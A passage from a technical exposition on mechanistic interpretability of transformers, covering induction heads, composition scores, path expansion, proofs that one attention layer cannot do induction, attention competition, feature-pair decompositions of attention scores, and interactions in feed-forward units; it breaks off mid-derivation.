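The best-known use of K-composition is the induction head. Suppose that a text contains token A followed by B, and that A has just appeared again. In the first Harry Potter book, for example, "Dursley" consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", so after "Mrs. Durs" a good guess for the next token is "ley". Here A is "urs" and B is "ley". The model can find B in three steps:

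1. At the position of B, a first-layer head attends to the previous token and writes "the token before me was A" into the residual stream.
2. At the second A, an induction head in the second layer forms a query that amounts to "who comes right after an A?". Its keys read what the previous-token head wrote, so the position of B gets a high score.
3. The induction head copies the embedding of B from that position, which raises the logit of B.

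This mechanism doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads work even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help.

To see how the two heads interact, suppose there are 100 positions, with a score of 10 at B and 0 everywhere else. The induction head gives B a weight of $e^{10}/(e^{10}+99) = 0.9955$. If full attention to B would add 8 to B's logit, the head adds 7.96. Without the previous-token head, all scores are 0 and the weight falls to 0.01.

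| Contribution to the logit of B | Previous-token head present | Previous-token head removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Induction head present** | 7.96 | 0.08 |
| **Induction head removed** | 0 | 0 |

The interaction is 7.96 − 0.08 − 0 + 0 = 7.88, almost a pure AND. Direct logit attribution would credit the induction head with the full 7.96 and the previous-token head with nothing. Ablating one head at a time gives effects of 7.96 and 7.88, which add up to about twice the actual total. And if we freeze the attention patterns before removing the previous-token head, B keeps its 7.96 and the interaction disappears. (A trained induction head typically attends to the first token when it finds no match, rather than spreading its attention evenly, but the loss would be similar.)

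### Induction heads in trained models

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence. The head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and it raises the logit of the token it attends to. The paper measures in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 500th and the 50th token of a text. Ablating induction heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The paper describes its evidence for large models with feed-forward layers as mainly correlational. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) reports that ablating a few induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B lowered performance on abstract pattern recognition by up to about 32%.

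These ablations remove the later head of the pair, so they don't test how it finds its target. The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer. On tokens where induction tends to help, replacing the outputs of two induction heads with their outputs on other text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The experiment then restored only the inputs that the heads use in the textbook explanation (queries and values from the token embeddings, and keys from the previous-token head) and took all other inputs from the other text. It measured how much of the loss increase this reversed.

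The textbook inputs restored only 35% of the difference. Later rows of the table allow more inputs, and the last column gives the product of the three separate results.

| Inputs allowed | Queries only restricted | Keys only restricted | Values only restricted | All restricted | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook story | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 36% |
| Also other first-layer heads, with attention patterns taken from other text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 63% |
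| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 77% |
| Also the real attention of four first-layer heads, for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 92% |

The product is within about one percentage point of the joint result in every row. If the damage from the three restrictions added up, the textbook story would have restored 20%. We would expect a product if the head needs its query, key and value to be right at the same time, since a good value doesn't help a head that attends to the wrong token. But the post measures loss rather than logits, so the scale may account for some of the pattern.

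The missing information was mostly about where to attend. Three first-layer heads often attend to earlier copies of the current token, and the induction heads use their output to form queries. The induction heads also seem to match on more than one preceding token, which would favour places where a longer stretch of text repeats. So K-composition with a previous-token head is part of the mechanism, but the two-head account leaves out much of how this model does induction.

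### Measuring composition from the weights

Ablating every pair of heads is expensive, so Elhage and colleagues also estimated composition from the weights alone. For K-composition between a first-layer head $g$ and a second-layer head $h$, the composition score is

$$\frac{\lVert M^h W^g \rVert_F}{\lVert M^h \rVert_F \, \lVert W^g \rVert_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high if $g$ writes in directions that $h$'s keys read, and zero if it writes only in directions that they ignore. Using the transpose of $M^h$ gives the score for Q-composition, and using $W^h$ gives the one for V-composition.

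Even unrelated heads have a small positive composition score. In a residual stream with $d$ dimensions, two randomly oriented matrices score about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 when $d = 768$. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. In their two-layer model, only K-composition between one previous-token head and several induction heads stood out.

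They later found that a software bug had affected this result. To save time, their code reordered the matrix products inside the norm. Reordering preserves the trace and nonzero eigenvalues of a product but can change its Frobenius norm, since $AB$ can be zero when $BA$ is not. The code had instead measured how much the induction head's query drew on the same directions that the previous-token head had written to. Induction heads should do exactly this, so the faulty score picked out induction very clearly and filtered out other composition. The corrected diagram still shows K-composition with the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. This fits the causal scrubbing experiment, where induction heads in another small model used more inputs than the standard account describes.

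Researchers can also use the score to track a circuit as it forms. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) measures K-composition over the training of a two-layer model. In the later stages, the heads that become induction heads show less K-composition with other first-layer heads.

This weight-based score works less well in larger models. *Talking Heads* (2024) reports that heads known to interact do not reliably score higher than random pairs. This may be partly because the norm averages over everything a head can write, while two heads may communicate through only one or two directions. *Talking Heads* splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces by singular value decomposition and scores the pieces separately, after which some pairs stand out clearly. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compares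 the subspaces that the heads' weights span. But no score based on weights alone can show that a head uses a channel on a given input, so a high score still has to be confirmed by ablation.

### How much each path length matters

A two-head path is not a separate object in the network, so one cannot simply zero it. Elhage and colleagues found a way to remove all paths above a given length at once:

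1. Run the model normally and save all attention patterns.
2. Run it again with those patterns. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream instead. Only the direct path reaches the logits. Record the loss.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. The logits now include the direct path and all single-head paths. Record the loss.
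4. Repeat step 3. Each repetition lets through paths with one more head.

This works because the heads in step 2 take only the embeddings as input, so the saved outputs are exactly the single-head terms. In step 3 the heads take the embeddings plus those terms, so their outputs also include the two-head terms. The fall in loss from one run to the next is the marginal effect of the added path length. An attention-only model with 12 layers of 12 heads has $13^{12}$ paths, or about 23 trillion, but the procedure needs only 14 runs.

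In the two-layer model, adding the two-head paths lowered the loss very little, so V-composition mattered little there, whether for individual pairs of heads or in aggregate. Elhage and colleagues expect it to matter more in larger models, where the number of virtual heads grows much faster than the number of heads.

The layers interact more than this result suggests, because the experiment only measures interactions that do not go through the attention patterns. Every run takes those patterns from the intact model, where Q- and K-composition have already shaped them. In the induction example above, the entire 7.96 would count as a single-head path, even though it almost vanishes without the previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that variants of the algorithm could isolate Q- and K-composition.

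### Why one attention layer is not enough

Induction needs two heads in sequence in the models described so far. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a single layer cannot do it by any other method unless the layer is very large. They define size as $h \times m \times p$, where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ the embedding dimension and $p$ the number of bits of precision. For an input of $n$ tokens, a one-layer model needs a size at least proportional to $n$. A two-layer model can do it with a constant number of heads, a constant embedding dimension and about $\log n$ bits of precision.

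The proof turns the transformer into a communication protocol. Alice has $k$ bits $f_1, \dots, f_k$. Bob has a number $i^*$ and wants to know the bit $f_{i^*}$. If only Alice can send a message, she must send at least $k$ bits, because she doesn't know which one Bob wants. Now write the sequence

$$e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2, \dots, e_k, f_k, ?$$

where Bob sets $e_{i^*}$ to "?" and all his other tokens to 0. The final "?" has appeared once before, and the token after it was $f_{i^*}$. A model that does induction will therefore output the bit that Bob wants.

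In a one-layer model, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average, which is a ratio of two sums over positions. The key and value at each position depend only on that position and its token, so both sums split into a part that Alice can compute and a part that Bob can compute. Alice can send her part as $m+1$ numbers per head, each with about $p$ bits of precision. Bob adds his part and computes the answer. The length of Alice's message is proportional to $hmp$, and since the message must contain at least $k = (n-1)/2$ bits, $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$.

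The argument fails with two layers, because a previous-token head can make the key at $f_i$ depend on $e_i$, and then neither Alice nor Bob can compute that position's term alone. The frozen path expansion did not show this dependence.

The theorem describes how a model's size must grow with input length. A layer with 12 heads, dimension 768 and 16-bit numbers has a size of 12 × 768 × 16, or about 147,000, so the bound does not rule out induction over a few thousand tokens. The theorem also assumes limited precision. Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, removed that assumption for a related task, looking up a function's value and then the value of the result. Even with infinite precision, a one-layer, one-head model needs either an embedding dimension or a final feed-forward network that grows as a power of $n$ to do this task. The result has to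 include some limit on the feed-forward network because, with infinite precision, the attention layer could pack the whole input into a single number and leave the rest of the computation to that network.

Tesfaye, Kujawa and colleagues (2026), in *Two (Narrow) Heads Are Better Than (An Arbitrarily Wide) One*, removed the limits on both dimension and precision, but for a model with one head and no feed-forward layer. Their basic task gives the model two tokens and a selector, and asks for the first token if the selector is 1 and the second if it is 2. Up to a positive factor, the model's preference for token $a$ over token $b$ is a sum of one number that depends on the order of the pair and another that depends on the selector. The preference must have these signs:

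| | Selector 1 | Selector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Order $a, b$** | positive | negative |
| **Order $b, a$** | negative | positive |

This is an XOR, which no sum can produce. The two positive cells add up to the same total as the two negative ones, so that total would have to be both above and below zero. The same argument shows that one head cannot do two-hop induction, a harder version of the task with two chained lookups. A second head in the same layer solves the selection task, because the selector can change how much weight one of the heads has left for the other tokens. When Tesfaye and colleagues trained models on all ordered pairs of tokens, the two-head models reached 100% accuracy, while the one-head models reached between 65% and 72%.

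*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough for induction even when the model must match the last $k$ tokens instead of just one. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) changes the attention mechanism so that each key directly exposes the preceding token. Without this change, a linear readout after one layer predicted the next token with an accuracy of 0.0086, where chance is 0.0078. When the change was strong enough, the answer was available after one layer in models of every depth tested. Induction requires a key that depends on two tokens, and a standard transformer needs a second layer to produce one.

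### Deep networks as ensembles of short paths

An older line of work reached a more additive picture of deep networks. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied image classifiers in which each module adds its output to a running sum, as transformer layers do. With three modules, the output is

$$y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\Big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)\Big).$$

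Data can pass through each module or skip it, so a network with $n$ modules has $2^n$ paths. Veit and colleagues proposed that these paths behave like an ensemble, a set of separate networks whose outputs are averaged.

Their evidence came from deleting modules after training. In a network with 54 modules, removing any single one made no noticeable difference, except for a few that reduce the image resolution. As they deleted more modules at random, the error rose smoothly, as it would in an ensemble losing members. Shuffling the order of modules also raised the error gradually. In VGG, a network without skip connections, removing any layer reduced accuracy to chance.

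The paths that matter in training were also short. Most paths in the network go through 19 to 35 modules, but nearly all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 modules, which make up 0.45% of all paths. Veit and colleagues then trained a network using only 23 randomly chosen modules at each step, so that training used mostly short paths. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network.

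None of this shows that the paths contribute independently. They share modules, so deleting one module removes half of all paths at once. They also meet inside nonlinear functions. The module $f_3$ receives a sum, and $f_3(a+b)$ is generally not $f_3(a)+f_3(b)$, so the network's output is not a sum over paths, as the logits of a frozen attention-only model are. Removing one path can change what another computes. The smooth rise in error is also weak evidence, since random deletions rarely hit a specific group of modules that depend on each other. The error still rose considerably, to about 20% with 10 of the 54 modules missing, and performance dropped severely with 20 missing.

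Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, worked out what the ensemble picture leaves out. They also note that it is inexact because the paths share parameters. If each module's output has a scale factor $\lambda$, and $z$ is the input to the stack, the output is

$$z + \lambda \sum_i F_i(z) + \lambda^2 \sum_{i<j} F_j'(z)\,F_i(z) + \dots$$

The first sum gives an additive account, treating every module as if it read the original input. The second has a term for every pair of modules, which measures how much a small change written by module $i$ alters the output of module $j$. Further terms involve larger groups of modules and higher derivatives.

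Small changes by each module do not guarantee additivity, because there are about $n^2/2$ pair terms, which together may not be negligible. If $\lambda = 1/n$, the $n$ single terms have a total weight of 1 and the pair terms a total weight of about 1/2, however deep the network is. Dherin and Munn found that networks without normalisation layers were more accurate with $\lambda$ near $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 modules, that gives total weights of 10 for the single terms and about 50 for the pair terms. Terms can cancel, so these totals do not give the actual size of the interactions.

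### Scoring links and checking them by knockout

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, developed UNPACK, a method that tracks Q- and K-composition as well as V-composition. It treats attention heads and feed-forward layers as the same kind of operation, in which scores determine how strongly each value is selected. A head selects among positions, and a feed-forward layer selects among its neurons. The scores are sums over what earlier components wrote, so one can calculate each component's share from a single run.

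The strength of a link into an attention head is the standard deviation, across positions, of the earlier component's contribution to the head's scores. Adding the same amount to every score would not change the softmax output, so only differences between positions matter. The strength of a link into a feed-forward layer is the length of the vector that the earlier component adds to the neurons' inputs.

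Chen and colleagues compared these link strengths with knockouts in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each knockout subtracted one component's output from the input of all later attention layers, or of all later feed-forward layers, and left the rest of the residual stream intact. Within each layer, they ranked components by total link strength and by how much the knockout increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for feed-forward layers.

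This is good evidence that the scores capture how much later layers depend on a component overall. It is weaker evidence about individual links, because each knockout cut many links at once. Chen and colleagues also tested only about five components per layer. They chose these to cover the range of scores, which makes them easier to rank correctly than five random components.

A second test examined specific connections. On prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", GPT-2 small completes the sentence with "Alice". Earlier work had mapped the heads involved using path patching, which replaces the signal on a single link with its value from another prompt. UNPACK traces the credit for the answer backwards and divides it among queries, keys and values at each head. In 98% of cases it found previous-token heads among the inputs to the induction heads' keys, with a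 median rank of 3. Heads that suppress the repeated name ranked first among the inputs to the queries of the heads that copy the answer, but only tenth among the inputs to their keys. The earlier work had found the same distinction.

These rankings leave out heads in the first layer, which receive a lot of credit on every prompt, even prompts where no name repeats. Including them moves the median rank of the previous-token heads from 3 down to 7. The components that path patching had identified mostly lost credit when the repeated name was gone, but the first-layer heads did not. Chen and colleagues conclude that the first-layer heads act like a constant bias, and that a component can make a large contribution without being necessary for the task.

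A component can also receive too little credit. UNPACK splits each head's credit equally between its queries, keys and values. In the induction example above, the previous-token head would receive a third of 7.96, or about 2.65, although removing it has an effect of 7.88. The three shares add up to the right total, but no division of that total could credit each necessary part with its full effect.

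## Finding interactions inside attention

Induction needs two layers, but an additive account that treats input tokens as its parts fails even for a single attention layer, for two separate reasons. First, a head's score for a position is the product of a query and a key, so it depends on pairs of features. Second, the softmax normalizes the scores across positions, so more attention to one token means less to the others.

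### Competition for attention

Take one head at one attending position. Let $s_j$ be the score of token $j$, and let $v_j$ be what the head would add to the logit of interest if it attended only to that token. Its actual contribution is the weighted average

$$o = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

If token $k$ has weight $a_k$, deleting it leaves $(o - a_k v_k)/(1-a_k)$, so the effect of having it there is

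$$\frac{a_k}{1-a_k}\,(v_k - o).$$

A token's effect on the output therefore depends on how its value compares with the average of the other tokens' values. A token with $v_k = 2$ raises the output if the other tokens' values average 1 and lowers it if they average 3.

Even a token that writes nothing can have a large effect. Suppose the text opens with a start token, which has a score of 0 and writes nothing. Token X has a score of 4 and $v = 5$, and token Y has a score of 6 and $v = 0$.

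| Head's contribution | Y present | Y removed |
|---|---|---|
| **X present** | 0.59 | 4.91 |
| **X removed** | 0 | 0 |

The interaction is 0.59 − 4.91 − 0 + 0 = −4.32. A negative interaction usually indicates redundancy, but here Y suppresses X by taking its attention and cannot replace it. Single ablations distinguish the two cases, because removing Y raises the output from 0.59 to 4.91, while removing one of two redundant inputs barely changes it. Replacing Y with a second copy of X does produce redundancy, since the output is then 4.95, barely more than with one copy.

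Competition between tokens is weak when they receive little attention in total. If the start token's score is 5 points above that of X, one copy of X gets 0.67% of the attention and two copies get 1.33%, nearly twice as much. So a head that puts most of its attention on the start token can look additive on ordinary text but stop being additive when another token matches its query strongly.

### Four strings that no sum can solve

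Elhage and colleagues described one-layer attention-only transformers as ensembles of bigrams and skip-trigrams. A bigram predicts the next token from the current one. A skip-trigram also uses one earlier token. For example, "keep" earlier in the text and "in" at the current position together raise the logit of "mind". If the contributions of skip-trigrams were additive, the logits after a given current token would be a sum over the earlier tokens.

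A language with only four strings is a counterexample:

- ACQT
- ADQF
- BCQF
- BDQT

The task is to predict the last letter. Since the current token is always Q, bigrams contribute only a constant. Let $f(x,y)$ be the log-odds of T against F when the first two letters are $x$ and $y$, and suppose that $f(x,y) = c + g(x) + h(y)$. Then

$$f(A,C) + f(B,D) = f(A,D) + f(B,C),$$

but the left side has to be positive and the right side negative.

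This is the XOR argument that Tesfaye and colleagues used for their selection task. T follows each of A, B, C and D half the time, so neither letter alone helps predict it, and a sum of the letters' separate effects can do no better than guessing.

Two heads in one layer can solve it. The table gives each head's attention score from Q to each token, and how much the token adds to the log-odds of T if it gets all of that head's attention.

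| Token | Head 1: score | Head 1: writes | Head 2: score | Head 2: writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| C | 0 | +5 | 0 | −5 |
| D | 0 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Q | −10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

On ACQ, head 1 gives C a weight of $1/(1+2e^{-10}) = 0.9999$ and adds 5 to the log-odds of T. Head 2 attends to A and adds almost nothing. On BCQ, head 1 attends almost entirely to B, leaving C a weight of 0.00005, and head 2 subtracts 5 from the log-odds.

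| String so far | Head 1 | Head 2 | Log-odds of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACQ | +5.0 | 0.0 | +5.0 |
| ADQ | −5.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |
| BCQ | 0.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| BDQ | 0.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

The correct letter gets a probability of 99.3% every time. If ablation means replacing A with B and C with D, the interaction of the two letters is 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20, although the log-odds never exceed 5 in either direction. The output is still exactly a sum over the two heads, and additivity fails only over tokens.

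A single head could not do this. Its output is not additive, but adding a constant $b$ to it gives log-odds with the same sign as $\sum_j e^{s_j}(v_j + b)$, because the softmax denominator is positive. The head's yes-or-no answer therefore depends on a sum with one term per token, and no such sum has the right signs. Two heads have different denominators, so this restriction does not apply to them.

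Longer patterns do not fix the problem in general. Skip-quadgrams, which use two earlier tokens, would handle these four strings. But the softmax makes each attention weight depend on every score, so for any fixed pattern length, one attention layer with enough heads and a large enough vocabulary can compute functions that a sum of such patterns can't.

### Olah's reply

Chris Olah, a co-author of the framework, accepted the example and said he hadn't realised that competition could produce this behaviour. But he still considered skip-trigrams the right units, as long as one remembers that they compete for attention. He compared them to proteins, which have binding affinities even though a protein with a higher affinity can block another from binding. He also explained that "independent" in the original paper referred to the heads, each of which implements its own set of skip-trigrams, not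 to the skip-trigrams within a head.

The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether a table of scores and values amounts to understanding the model. To the critics, understanding a parameter means being able to say what it does without looking at the other parameters or the data. They imagine a head that suggests related nouns in news articles but not in Python files, where it attends strongly to Python keywords and writes nothing. Someone who read the head's noun patterns off the weights would miss that they never operate in code.

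Olah prefers the full table to a list of which patterns block which in practice. The list depends on the training data and could fail on unusual inputs, and he cares most about whether models are safe on inputs unlike any that people have studied. The table also covers those inputs, but someone has to work out how the patterns compete each time.

The critics' point is the one that matters for additive accounts, because no entry in the table is a fixed contribution to the output. The table predicts a one-layer model exactly, but only after the softmax is computed. It is less clear how much this matters in trained models. One informal attempt to measure it found that bigrams and skip-trigrams described a one-layer language model fairly well but not excellently.

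### Can a transformer be additive at all?

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, proved a more general result. Their additive model gives each token a weight, which may depend on its position, and adds the weights to a constant. They showed that no transformer of the type they study can match such a model on all sequences up to some maximum length, unless the output is constant or depends only on the first token.

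In the proof, the transformer's input is one token repeated $k$ times. All attention scores are equal, so each copy gets a weight of $1/k$, and the output is the same for every $k$ because it depends on an average of identical vectors. An additive model, however, has to add another weight for each copy. Adding layers to the transformer doesn't change this, because the vectors at all positions remain identical to each other after each layer.

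The result assumes no positional embeddings, sequences of varying length, and an output read at a single token. The varying length is essential, because with a fixed number of tokens $n$ and equal scores, a head outputs $\frac1n\sum_j v_j$, which is exactly additive. So the theorem doesn't conflict with the good additive fits that Boix-Adsera and Tessler found for prompts with a fixed number of slots. The proof also doesn't apply when there is a special start token, because the share of attention left for that token shows how many copies there are.

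Leemann and colleagues argue that positional embeddings make little practical difference, since the feed-forward layer would have to undo the softmax for an exponentially growing number of sequences. This argument is heuristic, because an additive function is much simpler than an arbitrary table of all those sequences. Their experiments are better evidence. They generated texts from ten words, with labels drawn from log-odds that were an exact sum of word weights, and trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models with their usual positional embeddings. They then tested the models on repetitions of the word "perfect". The correct log-odds rise by 1.5 with each copy, and fully connected networks tracked this increase well, but the transformers' outputs were almost constant. However, texts of one repeated word would be rare in training, so this also tests extrapolation.

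Their alternative surrogate, SLALOM, gives each token a value $v$ and an importance $s$. It predicts the log-odds with the same softmax-weighted average as the single head above. In a film review, a word like "the" can have a positive value but such low importance that other words outweigh it. When Leemann and colleagues deleted up to ten random tokens from a text, SLALOM predicted the change in output with up to 70% less squared error than the next-best method. It ranked the tokens by importance only about as well as SHAP, a standard method that gives one score per token. The second number per token seems to help mainly with predicting the size of an effect.

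SLALOM has the same limits as a single attention head. It cannot solve the four-string problem or represent a double negative. For example, "never fails to impress" is praise, but if "never" and "fails" each have a negative value, their weighted average is negative whatever their importances.

### Explaining why a head attended where it did

Many attribution methods freeze the attention patterns, as the path expansion does, so that each token or earlier component gets a definite share of the output. On ACQ, freezing them assigns the full +5 to C and nothing to A, even though changing A to B reverses the answer.

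*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in Anthropic's attribution graphs. These graphs connect features, which are directions in a model's activations that stand for properties such as "name of an aunt or uncle". Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph for this prompt showed a strong link from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it did not show why the model attended to that token. Kamath and colleagues say this omission makes the graphs useless for many prompts.

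Their solution is to decompose the score. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each activation with a few features from a large dictionary, gives the residual stream at each position as a sum of feature vectors, plus a bias and an error. If $p_a$ are the vectors at the attending position and $r_b$ those at the attended one, the score is

$$x_i^\top M x_j = \sum_a \sum_b p_a^\top M r_b.$$

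Each term in the attention score pairs one feature from each position. The term is zero if either feature is absent, so it is an AND of the two. Listing the largest terms shows which pairs contributed most to the score. Olah's later restatement of the framework, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), also moves from tokens to features.

For "Aunt Sally", the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" only in the keys of a selected 3–10% of heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. For "Aunt Mary Sue", the attention score is roughly a sum of two products, because the cross terms are weak. One product comes from "Mary" in the query matching "token after Mary" in the key, and the other comes from the aunt-or-uncle features in the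 query and key matching each other.

The clearest interaction is in a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. The answer depends on whether the colour fits the fruit, so neither word has a fixed effect on it. The "yellow" and "red" versions of the question both had strong links from the banana token, and the linked features did not explain the different answers. The versions differed in which heads carried the links. In what the paper calls concordance heads, the product of banana and yellow features raises the score and the product of banana and red features lowers it. In discordance heads, the signs are reversed. Replacing yellow features with red ones in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

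### Other ways to split the score

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, need no dictionary of features, but they have to choose in advance which property to look for. They collect queries $q$ together with keys $k^+$ that match on the property and keys $k^-$ that do not, and compute

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\,k^{+\top}] - \mathbb{E}[q\,k^{-\top}].$$

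If the two groups differ only in the property, everything else cancels in $\Delta C$. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the directions in queries and keys that carry the property, and their number.

In Llama 3.1-8B, some heads pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, took up a single direction. Another task was to find which box held a given object, from a list of nine objects and their boxes. For this task, the heads matched both the object's position in the list (two or three dimensions) and its identity (nine or ten). Swapping either part between the keys of two boxes moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Some of the attention score remained unexplained.

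Both methods examine one head at a time, but a match can involve several heads. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into simple rank-one pieces, many of which span several heads. The attention score is then a sum of contributions from pairs of query and key pieces. One pair, active on nearly every token, produces attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing its query piece greatly reduced this attention in all of them, while removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect.

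Another query piece responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". Because it needs a matching key, it usually affects the model's output only when the verb follows a word like "it" or "there". The piece is just as active after "she" or "they", but removing it there usually makes little difference. An average score would not show that its effect depends on the preceding word.

### From scores to attention

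Terms that add in the attention score combine nonlinearly in the attention weights. Adding 3 to a token's score multiplies its odds of attention by about 20, which raises a weight of 0.01 to 0.17 and a weight of 0.50 to 0.95 but hardly changes a weight of 0.99. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains scores but not the competition between them, and that they must look for important inhibitory effects by hand.

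Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) raise the same issue in *HeadVis*, a follow-up that examines heads across ordinary text. A head can attend to one token if it is present and otherwise to another, simply by giving the first a higher score, and they don't know how often heads do this. Head 1 in the four-string model, for example, attends to B if B is present, and otherwise to C or D. The prompt ACQ has no B, so even a complete list of its feature pairs would not show that B could have received all the attention. Finding this out requires changing the other tokens.

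Such changes also helped Luger and colleagues understand a head that had looked confusing on ordinary text. They wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, but one of the cities is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. The head's query and key matrices create this preference by reversing a similarity. In the residual stream, a country's vector has a positive cosine similarity with the vectors of its own cities (mean +0.17), but the country's query has a negative one with those cities' keys (−0.47).

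Feature pairs can also fail to show where a rule stops applying. Another head links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the feature pairs suggested that it does so for every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation couples components in a similar way, because it divides all of them by a number that depends on their sum. Suppose component A adds 6 to a logit before normalisation, nothing else contributes to that logit, and the residual stream has a standard deviation of 2. The logit is then 3. If component B writes in a direction that doesn't contribute to the logit but raises the standard deviation to 3, the logit falls to 2. Without A, the logit is 0 whether or not B is present, so the interaction between A and B is 2 − 3 − 0 +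 0 = −1.

The size of this effect depends on how much of the variance a component supplies. If its output is uncorrelated with the rest, removing a component with 1% of the variance increases all other contributions by about 0.5%, while removing one with 30% increases them by about 20%. The normalisation before the unembedding scales all components' contributions by the same factor, so, bias terms aside, it changes the size of a logit difference but not its sign, whereas competition for attention can reverse the sign, as in the four strings.

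Normalisation steps before the last one rescale the inputs to queries and keys, and so affect where heads attend. Kamath and colleagues replace these steps with a linear approximation before they split the score, so they leave out how removing a component changes the divisor. For the last normalisation, one can recompute the divisor after each removal, as Baroni and colleagues did.

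## Finding products and AND-like units in feed-forward layers

Two features that enter the same unit of a feed-forward layer can interact through the unit's nonlinear function.

### One unit with two inputs

A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, build their theory on the fact that $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ is a logical AND when the inputs are 0 or 1. Its outputs on the four combinations are 0, 0, 0 and 1, which gives an interaction of exactly 1. The bias of −1 is what makes the unit an AND:

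| Bias | Neither input | One input | Both inputs | Interaction | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | sum |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +0.5 | active if either input is present |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | AND |
| −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | weaker AND |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | never active |

At a bias of −0.5, the unit acts as an OR in the sense that it is active whenever at least one input is present. Its output still shows synergy, because the first input adds 0.5 and the second adds 1. An OR with an interaction of −1 needs a function that levels off, such as $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$, which gives 0, 1, 1 and 1. Here the input weights are negative, the bias is +1, and the next layer subtracts the unit's output. With input weights of opposite signs, $\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ is 1 only when $x_1$ is present without $x_2$. This also has an interaction of −1, but here it is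 because $x_2$ suppresses the response to $x_1$. Since ReLU's slope never decreases, the bias can change the size of an interaction but not its sign, which is the sign of the product of the two input weights and the output weight.

Other active features shift the total just as the bias does. The unit $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-1)$ is an AND of $x_1$ and $x_2$ when $x_3$ is absent and a plain sum of them when $x_3$ is present. Its Möbius expansion has a coefficient of +1 for each pair and −1 for the triple. So the weights of a ReLU unit show which features could interact, but whether they do depends on the rest of the input.

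### Gated and bilinear units

Many current language models use gated units, which multiply two quantities. The most common version is SwiGLU, which *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) describes as standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. Each unit takes the dot products of the residual stream $x$ with two directions, $w$ and $v$, and outputs $(w\cdot x)\,\text{Swish}(v\cdot x)$. $\text{Swish}(z)=z/(1+e^{-z})$ is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive and close to 0 when $z$ is very negative, so the second factor acts as a gate on the first.

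Without the Swish function, this is a bilinear unit, $(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)$. Let $w_i$ and $v_i$ be the amounts that feature $i$ adds to the two factors, and let $W$ and $V$ be the totals from all features other than $i$ and $j$. The interaction of $i$ and $j$ is

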